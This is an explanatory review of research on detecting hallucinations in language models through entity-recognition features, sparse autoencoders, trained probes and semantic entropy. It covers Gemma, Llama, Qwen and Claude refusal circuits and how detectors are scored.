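# Entity-recognition features and trained probes as hallucination detectors in language models

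## What is being detected, and with what tools

A language model writes by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) after another. A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false or that the available facts do not support. Researchers disagree about how broadly to use the term. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, cite a survey that counted 31 frameworks for hallucination, and they apply the term to every kind of error, including bias and failures of common sense. Research on entities (named people, places and works) mostly uses it only for wrong facts about those entities.

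Many hallucinations correspond to patterns in the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each token. Researchers have built two kinds of detector that use these patterns. An entity-recognition feature is a direction in the activations that is active mainly on names the model has facts about, or mainly on names it has none about. A trained probe is a small classifier that researchers fit on labelled activations, usually to predict which answers are wrong. Most published measurements of either detector come from open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, whose activations anyone can read. These measurements are weaker evidence about the leading commercial models, where outsiders mostly lack this access.

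### Recognition, knowledge and truth

The question "Does the model know this?" can be about recognition, knowledge or truth. Recognition is whether the model learned anything about the named entity in training. Knowledge is whether it can produce the particular fact the user wants. Truth is whether the answer it gave is correct.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) uses Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist, as a test case. LeBron James, a real player, serves as a comparison here. A model has to complete three sentences.

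| Sentence to complete | Name recognized? | Fact known? | Answer true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player Wilson Brown was born in the city of … | No | No | No, whatever city comes out |
| The player LeBron James had a third-grade teacher named … | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| The player LeBron James was born in the city of … | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the model writes "Akron" |

A detector of unfamiliar names misses the teacher sentence because the name is familiar, but the answer is still likely to be invented. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes this type of failure in the company's model Claude, which can recognize a name, have no other information about the person, and answer anyway. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) separately measures made-up facts about unknown subjects, as in the Brown case, and made-up facts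 about known subjects when the requested fact is missing, as in the teacher case.

A language model can recognize a name without being able to answer reliably about the person. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four Polish models of 1.5 to 11 billion parameters on 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure real ones and 42 invented ones. A probe on the activations separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly in every model. Brzezinka then sampled five one-sentence answers about each famous athlete and counted the athletes for whom all five were correct. From the smallest model to the largest, the counts were 0, 2, 10 and 19 out of 42. The grader was harsh and failed some answers only because a length limit had cut them off, but the counts also rose with model size under a more lenient rubric, at 6, 16, 24 and 33. Recognition may have been similar across the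 models partly because famous and invented names are easy to tell apart, which left larger models little room to improve. Still, the smallest model separated famous athletes from invented ones without getting all five answers right for any famous athlete under the stricter grading, so recognition alone is not enough to infer knowledge.

A model can also give a wrong answer despite having the relevant knowledge. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, first found questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly when asked directly. They then changed the wording around the question while keeping its meaning, and the same model sometimes answered wrongly. This happened in all three models they tested, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table could therefore include a fourth row, in which the model recognizes James and can name his birthplace, but on this occasion writes "Cleveland".

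An error may even come from an association the model learned in training. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*. The names "Barack Obama" and "Chicago" occur together so often in training text that a model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", which is false. The same association would lead it to the right answer for "Barack Obama taught law in the city of". A detector that responds to whether the model is recalling something about Obama would treat the two completions alike.

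### Where a detector reads

Inside the model, each token has a vector, a list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. Interpretability researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and the usual reference for the picture is Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Leaving out details, one layer does this:

h(next layer) = h(this layer) + what attention adds + what the feed-forward block adds

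Attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the feed-forward block works on each token separately. The smallest model in Brzezinka's study has 32 layers and represents each token with 1,536 numbers at each layer; the largest has 50 layers and uses 4,096 numbers. A detector reads from a particular layer and token, and the choice of token limits what it can detect.

Cheang and colleagues, following earlier work by Geva and others, describe factual recall in three steps. Early layers gather the model's stored information about the subject at the tokens of its name. Attention in the middle layers moves that information to the last token of the prompt, and the upper layers extract the attribute needed to complete the sentence. When recall works for a prompt about LeBron James that ends in "of", facts about him build up at "James", attention moves them to "of", and the upper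 layers extract "Akron".

Ferrando and colleagues look for recognition at the last token of the name. Names often take several tokens (between 2 and 11 for the athletes in Brzezinka's study, depending on the model), and the model has processed the whole name only when it reaches the last one. But the two James sentences in the table are identical up to and including "James". These models process text from left to right, so later tokens don't change the activations at earlier ones. The activations at "James" are therefore the same in both sentences, and no detector that reads only there can flag the teacher sentence and pass the birthplace one. If a question put its key words before the name, the activations at that token could carry some information about the request, but the answer would still come later.

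By the last token of the prompt, the model has processed both the name and the request, so a detector there can in principle respond to whether the particular fact is available. At the name itself, an invented name might produce unusual activations just because it is a rare string of characters, regardless of what the model has learned. Brzezinka measured at both places and based the headline results on the end of the prompt. But as Orgad and colleagues point out, the answer does not exist yet at that point. If the same prompt gives "Akron" on one run and "Cleveland" on the next, the activations at the end of the prompt are the same both times, so a detector there can at best estimate how likely the model is to answer correctly.

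A detector has to read the answer tokens to judge the answer the model actually gave. Orgad and colleagues single out the exact answer tokens, those whose replacement would change whether the response is correct. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", that means "Hartford". A detector has the most information at this position, but it can interrupt or mark a false statement only after the model has begun to make it.

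### A linear probe and a sparse autoencoder

The usual probe is logistic regression. It takes the residual-stream vector h at the chosen layer and token and computes

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The vector w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. The product w·h measures how far the activations point along the direction w. The sigmoid function σ converts the sum w·h + b into a value between 0 and 1, so 0 becomes 0.5, 2 becomes 0.88, and −2 becomes 0.12. To fit w and b, researchers collect labelled activations and adjust the weights to reduce the total penalty. The penalty is −log p for an item labelled hallucinated and −log(1 − p) for an item labelled correct, so a confident mistake gets a large penalty. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula to every token a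 model writes, with labels that mark each name, date or citation as supported or fabricated. A whole name gets the highest score among its tokens.

A sparse autoencoder starts from a different aim. Nobody gives it labels. Its training task is to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions out of a very large dictionary, and to lose as little as possible in doing so. In the version that Ferrando and colleagues use, an encoder first computes a raw score for every direction in the dictionary from the activation vector x:

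z = x·W_enc + b_enc

Each direction has its own threshold θ. A raw score at or below the threshold becomes zero, and a score above it passes through unchanged. With a threshold of 1.5, for instance, a raw score of 1.4 turns into 0 while a score of 1.6 stays 1.6. The surviving scores are the feature activations a(x), and most of them are zero on any given token. A decoder then adds the corresponding directions back together:

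x̂ = a(x)·W_dec + b_dec

Training adjusts the matrices, constants and thresholds to reduce the loss

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·‖a(x)‖₀

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The other term counts the active features, and λ sets the penalty for each one. If λ is zero, the network can use any number of features without penalty. Raising λ makes it use fewer, and researchers hope that each remaining feature will correspond to something a person can interpret, such as a sentiment, a topic, or an unfamiliar name.

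The features in a dictionary of this kind come without labels, so finding the ones that track whether a name is familiar requires labeled examples of familiar and unfamiliar names. Ferrando and colleagues asked the model for facts about thousands of players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. They scored each feature by taking the share of unknown names on which it was active and subtracting the share of known names on which it was active. A feature that is active on 90% of the unknown names and 5% of the known ones would score 0.85. They calculated this score separately for each of the four types of entity. After excluding features that were active on more than 2% of random text, they chose the feature whose lowest score across the four types was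 highest.

The common description of features as label-free is true of how they are learned, but not of how one is chosen as a detector. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), which compares six ways of separating real entities from fake ones, lists logistic regression as supervised and a single sparse autoencoder feature as unsupervised. That is accurate about how each direction was produced, but a researcher still had to pick the one feature out of thousands, in practice by comparing known names with unknown ones.

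Before the threshold, a feature's score is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, just like the sum inside a probe. A probe's weights are chosen to best separate the labelled examples, and they may blend many unrelated cues if that helps. A feature's weights are instead learned by reconstructing activations in general, and labels are used only to choose among the existing features. With plenty of good labels, a probe should therefore fit those labels at least as well as any single feature can. But a feature is much less able to fit accidental patterns in a small dataset, and since it was not made for one test, there is some reason to think it is a unit the model itself uses.

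The labels usually differ in kind as well. Ferrando and colleagues label names, while Obeso and colleagues label what a model wrote. Brzezinka's probe has the same formula as the one Obeso and colleagues use, but its labels separate famous athletes from invented ones, so it is a recognition detector even though it is a trained probe. Labels for names can also be wrong. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) points out that a model may recognize a person through one fact and fail to recall another, so a test that depends on a single fact will count some familiar people as unknown. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge this risk and the opposite one, since a model can guess an attribute of somebody it has no information about. When a study reports that a probe beats a feature or the reverse, it therefore matters whether the two had the same labels and read the same token.

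### How to score a detector

A detector gives each item a number, and somebody has to decide how high is too high. Suppose it has scored four hallucinated answers and ten correct ones:

- Hallucinated: 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.30
- Correct: 0.85, 0.50, 0.45, 0.40, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.10, 0.05

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which some papers shorten to AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucination scores above a randomly chosen correct item. The four hallucinations and ten correct answers here form 40 pairs. The hallucination at 0.90 scores above all ten correct answers, those at 0.80 and 0.60 each score above nine, and the one at 0.30 scores above six. The detector therefore ranks 34 of the 40 pairs correctly, an AUROC of 0.85. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

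To measure recall at 10% false positives, we first choose a threshold that wrongly flags at most 10% of correct answers, which here means one of the ten. A threshold of 0.55 wrongly flags only the correct answer that scored 0.85 and catches three of the four hallucinations, so recall is 75%. If the user tolerated no false alarms, the threshold would have to rise above 0.85 and recall would fall to 25%.

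Two detectors with the same AUROC can catch different shares of fabrications at a given false-positive rate. Obeso and colleagues tested several detectors on long answers by the open model Llama-3.3-70B. One used the spread of the model's next-token probabilities, and another used semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies across repeated answers. Both had an AUROC of 0.71, but at a 10% false-positive rate the token-based score caught 30% of the fabricated entities and semantic entropy caught 39%.

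Their linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.87 on the same test and caught 65% of fabricated entities at a 10% false-positive rate. Its usefulness to a user also depends on how common hallucinations are, which neither AUROC nor recall takes into account. If 10 in every 100 entities are fabricated, the probe will catch 6 or 7 of them and wrongly flag 9 of the 90 genuine ones, so more than half of its alarms will be false.

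Small samples also inflate a detector's score, particularly when the researcher tries every layer and reports the best. Brzezinka checked for this by randomly shuffling the labels of 84 names and repeating the whole search. Although the shuffled labels carried no real signal, one shuffle in twenty still produced a probe with an AUROC above roughly 0.72 to 0.74, depending on the model, so a reported 0.70 from a study of that size and design is not evidence of a signal.

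AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged. The scores can serve as probabilities only if they are calibrated, so that, for example, 70% of the items scored 0.7 turn out to be hallucinated. A high AUROC also doesn't show that the model uses the signal. Researchers test this by steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs and checking whether its behaviour changes.

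## Tracing the features and circuit that recognize known entities

Researchers have tested whether recognition influences what a model writes by changing features inside the model and checking whether its answers change. Ferrando and colleagues did this with open models from Google and Meta, and a team at Anthropic did it with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. Both groups found a link between recognition and refusal. Later experiments raise doubts about how much of the behaviour these features explain and whether other models work the same way.

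### Finding the features

Ferrando and colleagues took their names from Wikidata, a free database of structured facts. They collected 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs, each with several attributes. A player came with a birthplace, a birth date and teams, and a song with an artist, album, year and genre. The base versions of Gemma 2, Google's family of open models, then had to complete sentences about these attributes. (A base model has only learned to continue text. A chat model is a base model with further training to answer questions as an assistant.)

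Ferrando and colleagues classed names with two or more correct attributes as known and names with none as unknown, and left out names with exactly one. This makes the labels cleaner but removes the half-known names, which are probably the hardest for a detector. The researchers used half of the remaining names to choose features and 40% to test them.

An unknown-name feature's separation score is its activity on unknown names minus its activity on known names. For a known-name feature, the subtraction is reversed. The invented numbers below show why features were chosen by their lowest score across the four types rather than their average.

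| Feature (illustrative) | Players | Films | Cities | Songs | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

Feature A has the better average but barely works for cities, so the rule picks B. A might respond to something specific to sport and entertainment, while B is a better candidate for a general signal of unfamiliarity.

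In Gemma 2 2B, the best scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off. The features that worked for all four types also clustered in the middle layers, and Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar pattern. We would expect this if the model has to combine the tokens of a name before any feature can respond to the whole name.

The chosen features react to small changes in a name. The known-name feature is active on "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and the unknown-name feature is active on "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". But they make many mistakes. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested the two Gemma 2 2B features on 800 held-out names and measured an AUROC of 0.874 for the known-name feature and 0.745 for the unknown-name feature. An AUROC of 0.745 means that, given one known and one unknown name,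 the feature ranks them correctly about three times in four.

Ferrando and colleagues also tried 283 songs released after the models' training cutoff, about which the models should have had no information.

| Share of new songs on which the feature was active | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-name feature | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |
| Unknown-name feature | 53% | 55% | 76% |

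The difference is in the expected direction in all three models, but in the two Gemma models the unknown-name feature was inactive on almost half of the new songs. Some of the titles may have appeared in the training data, for example because an older song has the same name, so even a perfect detector might not flag every new song.

Ferrando and colleagues concluded that token predictability alone could not explain the features. It would have been a simpler explanation, since after "Michael" a model assigns a much higher probability to "Jordan" than to "Joordan". They compared each feature's activation with the probability that the model had given to the token, over a large sample of web text. The correlations in the three models ranged from 0.00 to 0.07.

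This test is weaker than it looks, because a feature that is rarely active can't have a high correlation with anything that varies on every token. By a rough calculation, a feature active on 0.5% of tokens, all of which the model had been almost certain of, would have a correlation of only about 0.1. The known-name feature in Gemma 2 2B is active on 0.6% of tokens and had a correlation of 0.067, which is not negligible compared with that 0.1. The unknown-name feature had a correlation of zero, which is better evidence that it responds to something else. However, the tokens it is active on tend to be somewhat less predictable than average.

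### How recognition could affect the answer

Ferrando and colleagues next looked for the attention heads that fetch facts. Each layer has several heads, and each head copies different information. To find the relevant ones, they used activation patching. They ran the model on a sentence about a known player, saved its activations, and copied one of them into a run on the same sentence with an unknown player's name. If copying a head's output makes the known player's team more likely, that head carries information about the known player.

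Two heads in Gemma 2 2B, at layers 18 and 20, mattered for all four entity types. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, their output favoured words such as "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of his teams. For the song "Boombastic", it favoured "reggae" and "Jamaican". The output also contains some noise. For the German town of Detmold, one head favoured the unrelated word "Lancaster" as well as the fitting "Westfalen".

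Both heads put more weight on the last token of a name for known entities than for unknown ones. To test whether the recognition features cause this, Ferrando and colleagues added each feature's direction at the name and measured the change in attention across later heads. For comparison, they did the same with ten randomly chosen features at the same strength, using 100 prompts. The table shows how many of the ten comparisons gave a statistically significant difference in the expected direction.

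| Model | Known-name feature raises attention to the name | Unknown-name feature lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The exception is the unknown-name feature in Gemma 2 9B. That model's second-ranked unknown-name feature passed nine of the ten comparisons, but trying more features makes a positive result more likely. Overall, the results support a plausible mechanism in which the heads that fetch facts take less from a name the model does not recognize.

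Adding the unknown-name direction also makes the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline almost every question about unknown entities. But adding a direction can push a feature far beyond its values on ordinary text, so the resulting behavior may not reflect how the model normally works. Che and Li therefore set the unknown-name feature to a value near the top of its natural range. The share of questions that Gemma declined rose by only 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 4.2.

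They also matched 148 questions about unknown entities with similar questions about known ones. Gemma declined to answer the unknown ones 27.7 percentage points more often. Copying the unknown-name feature's value from each unknown question into its known partner reproduced 12% of this gap, and copying the known-name feature's value reproduced 5%. Copying values from the known questions into the unknown ones removed 7% of the gap for the unknown-name feature and 20% for the known-name feature. None of these four effects was statistically distinguishable from zero.

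The activations at the name do matter, however. Che and Li compared questions that used an entity's common name with questions that used a rare alias, such as "BFP4F" for the video game *Battlefield Play4Free*. Accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name. Copying the whole activation vector from the common name to the alias recovered 10.6 of those points, but copying only the known-name feature recovered none. A single feature therefore seems to capture little of the information at the name that the model uses.

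A direction that Che and Li computed from the difference between average activations for known and unknown entities did better, but not consistently. Copying its value from questions about unknown entities into questions about known ones reproduced 89% of the gap in refusals in Llama 3.1 8B and 27% in Gemma 2 2B. The reverse change removed 7% of the gap in Llama and 61% in Gemma. The 7% figure may be low because later parts of the model compensate for a change at a single token. These experiments measured answers and refusals, so they don't show whether the features' natural values are enough to shift attention.

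### A feature for uncertain answers

A recognition feature at the name doesn't show whether the model lacks the particular fact being asked for. Ferrando and colleagues therefore looked for a different feature that would predict a wrong answer. They used chat models, discarded the questions that the model declined to answer, and read the activations at the marker that opens the model's turn, just before the answer begins.

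For each feature they compared the average activation before correct answers with the average before wrong ones:

t = (mean for correct − mean for wrong) / √(variance for correct / number correct + variance for wrong / number wrong)

A large value, positive or negative, means the two averages differ by much more than chance would produce. This score uses how strongly a feature is active, while the separation score only uses whether it is active. Ferrando and colleagues chose the strength-based score because a model might be slightly uncertain even when it recalls the right fact. As before, they picked the feature that did best on its worst entity type.

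The best feature came from Gemma 2B IT, a first-generation chat model, rather than the Gemma 2 2B used in the earlier experiments. On ordinary web text, it is active where information is missing, as when the cause of a fire "remains under investigation" or the details of a game release are "TBA". As a detector of wrong answers, it had an AUROC of 0.732 and an F1 score of 72 out of 100. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of errors caught, and it is hard to interpret without knowing how many answers were wrong. If 56% were wrong, a detector that flagged every answer would also score 72. The AUROC doesn't have this problem, and 0.732 is a moderate result, though it covers only films, cities and songs because the model declined nearly every question about players.

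Asking a model whether it knows something may not help much. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew various entities, and it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones. Adding the unknown-name direction weakened this tendency for known entities, and adding the known-name direction slightly strengthened it for unknown ones. The features therefore somewhat influence what the model reports about its own knowledge, but those reports are unreliable.

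### The default refusal circuit in Claude

Ferrando and colleagues started with features and looked for their effects, whereas Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced single answers by Claude 3.5 Haiku back to the features that produced them. They trained a more readable substitute for the model's feed-forward blocks, with 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each prompt, they calculated how much each active feature raises or lowers the activity of the others and the score of the next word, then dropped the weak connections and grouped similar features by hand.

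The researchers call the resulting diagram an attribution graph. The substitute model is imperfect, so a graph is only a hypothesis about how Claude works. To test it, they raised or lowered the activity of groups of features in the original model and checked whether the output changed as the graph predicted.

One prompt concerns Michael Batkin, a name Claude does not associate with any athlete. When the model has to continue the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it writes "Pickleball". When a user asks Claude the same thing as a question, it apologizes and writes that it can't find a record of such a sports figure.

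The graph for the apology contains two competing paths. Features related to sports push the model towards naming a sport. A group that Lindsey and colleagues label "can't answer" pushes it towards the apology, and has the stronger effect. These features get input from features that are active on any prompt in the chat format, so they are on by default. They also get input from features for unfamiliar names, which seem to be on by default whenever a name appears.

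Claude knows the answer to the same question about Michael Jordan. In the graph for that question, features related to Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" group. Lindsey and colleagues then changed the features directly.

| Question | Change to the features | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| Which sport does Michael Batkin play? | Raised "known answer" and "known entity" | Named a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
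| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | Lowered "known answer" | Sometimes wrote words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | Raised "unknown name" | Did not refuse |

The Batkin result is the clearest support for the circuit, because switching on the signal for a known answer was enough to make Claude invent an answer instead of refusing. The Jordan results fit the circuit less well. If refusal were simply the default in the absence of recognition, lowering the "known answer" features should have produced a clear refusal, but it only sometimes produced a hint of doubt. Raising the "unknown name" features should also have pushed Claude towards refusing. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that interesting effects required changes much larger than the features' normal activations, and that they have probably found only part of the mechanism.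 Che and Li raised a similar concern about Gemma.

The graphs also can't test the mechanism that Ferrando and colleagues proposed, in which recognition changes how much attention a name gets, because they take Claude's attention pattern on a prompt as given. The two accounts are compatible, since a model could both retrieve fewer facts about an unfamiliar name and be more likely to refuse, but neither study confirms the other's mechanism.

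### A familiar name with a missing fact

The circuit could explain one kind of hallucination. If the features that suppress refusal respond to the name, they may suppress refusal even when the model doesn't know the fact the user wants.

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When they asked the same about Josh Batson, a member of their team, Claude said it could not confidently name one. The "known answer" features were inactive for Batson, and switching them on made Claude invent a paper. For Karpathy, several "known answer" and "known entity" features were active, though less strongly than for Michael Jordan. When the researchers reduced the activity of these features enough, Claude declined to answer.

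This example doesn't quite fit Anthropic's summary for general readers, in which Claude knows only the person's name. Claude evidently associated Karpathy with deep learning, since it picked a well-known paper from his field. The error is closer to the case of LeBron James's third-grade teacher.

Lindsey and colleagues also assume that Claude had not learned of any real paper by Karpathy. It may instead have learned of one and failed to retrieve it, as in the errors that Simhi and colleagues studied. In either case, the experiment shows that the recognition features helped to prevent a refusal. It does not show whether Claude has a separate signal for knowing the particular fact. Lindsey and colleagues write that the model may only be making a plausible guess about what it knows, based on who the question is about.

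### Do other models refuse by default?

"Default" can describe how often a model declines to answer when it lacks a fact, which researchers can measure by counting refusals. It can also describe what the model does when no feature overrides it, which requires examining the model's internals. The evidence from Claude is of this second kind, while most of the evidence from other models consists of counts.

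Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, argues that Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, attempts an answer by default and refuses only in special cases, rather than the reverse. On 784 factual questions, the model gave 235 correct answers and 402 wrong ones, and declined 147 times. All the refusals were on questions about events after its training cutoff. On 153 questions about obscure facts from before the cutoff, it was wrong 102 times and never declined.

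Many of these obscure questions, such as who won Best Actor at the 1968 Oscars, concern familiar topics, so they don't cleanly test whether a model refuses by default. A circuit like Claude's might recognize the Oscars, suppress the refusal, and produce a wrong answer, as Claude's did for Karpathy. PopQA, a public question set that includes many little-known entities, provides better evidence. Qwen3-1.7B declined only 1.7% of its questions.

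Kazei also searched inside the model with a sparse autoencoder of 32,768 features. One feature, which promotes the word "As", was active before every refusal. Qwen's refusals usually begin with that word ("As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023..."). The same feature was also active before about half of the wrong answers. Kazei found no comparable feature for wrong answers, only ones related to topic, phrasing and the format of an attempted answer. Kazei concludes that the model has no special state for making something up, and that it produces wrong answers through its usual process when it lacks the fact.

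But the search could easily have missed such a feature in Qwen. It used one dictionary, at one point near the end of the network, and that dictionary accounted for only about half of the variance in the activations on these questions. The dictionary also came from the base model, while the questions went to the chat model. Kazei read the last token of the prompt, whereas the recognition features in Gemma are in the middle layers at the last token of the name.

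Llama 3.2 3B declined 475 (97.5%) of the 487 post-cutoff questions that it failed to answer correctly, compared with 37% for Qwen3-1.7B. Nearly all of these questions mention a year, so Llama might decline them because of the recent dates rather than because it lacks the knowledge. However, it also declined 62.9% of the PopQA questions, so its refusals are not limited to recent events.

Kazei groups Llama with Claude because of this refusal rate, but did not look for a default circuit inside Llama. Ferrando and colleagues added the known-name direction to a larger Llama model, Llama 3.1 8B, and its refusals did not fall. This is evidence against the grouping, because refusals should fall if the model has a circuit like Claude's.

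Kazei also puts Gemma 2 in this group, citing Ferrando and colleagues. They showed that recognition features can change how often Gemma refuses, but they did not claim that it refuses by default. Che and Li found that the unmodified chat version of Gemma 2 2B declined only 33% of 400 questions about unknown entities. If "default" means the more common response, Gemma's default is to attempt an answer.

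Even within one model, the tendency to decline can depend on the subject. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) tested several models on little-known Polish entities, and only Gemma-4 ever declined to answer. It declined in 52–64% of its responses about real people but only 3% of its responses about cities. Better knowledge of cities is unlikely to explain a gap this large, since the model was usually right about only 13 of the 149 entities it did answer about. The study attributes the gap to a policy of caution about people, in addition to any familiarity signal the model has.

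A likely source of these differences is the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Claude guessed "Pickleball" when it was only continuing a sentence, and Lindsey and colleagues trace its default refusal to features for the chat format. Kazei points out that Meta trained Llama 3 to refuse questions that it had been answering confidently and wrongly, and that the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such stage. However, Ferrando and colleagues quote Google's technical report on Gemma 2, which mentions training data that encourages refusals in order to reduce hallucinations, so the contrast with Gemma is less sharp. Isolating the effect would require training the same base model with and without the refusal stage, which Kazei lists as future work.

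Safety training might also help explain why some models refuse so much more than others. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared refusals for lack of knowledge with refusals of harmful requests in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each model, Son and colleagues computed the direction that separates each kind of refusal from matched ordinary questions. At the layer where the two directions agreed best, their cosine similarity was 0.71 to 0.79 in the original models, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. A classifier trained only on safety refusals also identified knowledge refusals with 81–86% accuracy. Training a model to refuse harmful requests could therefore make it more likely to decline unfamiliar questions too, though the study did not show that this explains the differences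 between models.

### From single cases to error rates

Causal tracing can establish what produced a particular answer. In the Karpathy case, lowering a few groups of features turned an invented answer into a refusal. A correlation across thousands of questions could not show that these features contributed to the error. But the experiment doesn't measure what share of Claude's hallucinations such misfires account for.

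Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure covers all the prompts, including poetry, arithmetic and medical questions, so it is not the share of hallucinations that the circuit explains. They also chose their published examples from the successes. If the prompts that produce readable graphs tend to have simple mechanisms, the published circuits will be simpler than the typical circuit.

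To measure an error rate, researchers must choose a sample of questions without knowing how the analysis will turn out, then check every answer. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that understanding the circuit for one short prompt took a few hours of human work. At two hours each, 500 questions would take 1,000 hours, or about half a year for one person. Once researchers have a single feature or a trained probe, running it takes only a small calculation per token, so they can test it on thousands of answers and count how many errors it catches.

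## Trained probes and semantic entropy on short answers

Hallucinations are easiest to count on short factual questions, because each question has a reference answer and the reply usually contains a single fact to check. Researchers have used these questions to test accuracy probes, which are trained to predict wrong answers, and semantic entropy, which needs repeated answers but no activations. A semantic-entropy probe predicts semantic entropy from the activations without sampling extra answers. Nearly all the tests used open models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and a few used models of 70 billion.

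### Training a probe on right and wrong answers

*Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (Miftakhova and Zaytsev, 2026) describes two early studies on detecting errors from inside a model. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) studied whether models can estimate the probability that they know an answer. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained classifiers on hidden-layer activations and could predict whether a statement was true, both for statements the model had generated and for those it was given.

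Orgad and colleagues used a more realistic setup in 2024. They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on ten datasets, letting them answer at any length with greedy decoding (always taking the most probable next token). They compared each answer with the reference, mostly by automatic rules, and discarded refusals. They fitted a linear probe to the activations at one layer and one token, choosing the layer that worked best on validation data. The table gives AUROC on TriviaQA.

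| Score | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Probe at the last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Lowest token score within the exact answer, no training | 0.75 | 0.79 |

In both models, the probe works best when it reads from the exact answer, but finding that answer takes an extra step, for which Orgad and colleagues used another language model. The method in the last row uses only the scores the model gave its own output tokens. Its result is within 0.04 of the best probe's for Llama and within 0.10 for Mistral, so much of what the probe picks up is also available without looking inside the model.

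Probes also did poorly on datasets they were not trained on. Most scored above chance, but they rarely beat the untrained token score. The exceptions were mainly probes trained on one task and tested on another that needs similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions.

### Predicting an error before the answer exists

A probe at the end of the question could let a system decline or look something up before it writes anything. Liang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Trust Your Feelings*, tested such probes on five chat models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They sampled five answers to each question and scored them for consistency, counting the top 35% as correct and the bottom 35% as incorrect. They labelled a question "known" if all five answers were correct and "unknown" if all five were incorrect. The best probes distinguished known from unknown questions with over 85%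 accuracy in most setups. However, the test left out every question with mixed results, which are probably the hard cases.

Miftakhova and Zaytsev keep the mixed questions and change the label instead. They sample ten answers to each question and train the probe on the share that are wrong. Suppose the greedy answer is right but four of the ten samples are wrong. A label based on the greedy answer would be 0, while theirs is 0.4. The training penalty for this question is

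−[0.4 log p + 0.6 log(1 − p)]

which is smallest when the probe's output p is 0.4. This suits a probe at the end of the question, where the activations are the same whichever answer follows.

Their probe also uses the whole question. It averages the token activations using learned weights, so a few informative words can dominate the average. The table shows the AUROC range across five models of up to 9 billion parameters.

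| Probe | SQuAD | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer: linear, plain average over tokens | 0.56–0.70 | 0.59–0.64 | 0.57–0.60 |
| Before the answer: weighted average, greedy labels | 0.65–0.85 | 0.63–0.79 | 0.54–0.75 |
| Before the answer: weighted average, share-wrong labels | 0.69–0.86 | 0.66–0.82 | 0.59–0.75 |
| After the answer: weighted average, share-wrong labels | 0.79–0.88 | 0.68–0.77 | 0.68–0.75 |

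The new labels help in most cases, by up to about 8 points. The larger gain from weighting the tokens is harder to interpret because the linear probe in the first row averages over every token at the last layer. A linear probe at one well-chosen token and layer would be a tougher comparison. Predicting early hurts most clearly on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. For three of the five models, AUROC there was at least 6 points lower for predictions made before the answer than for those made after it.

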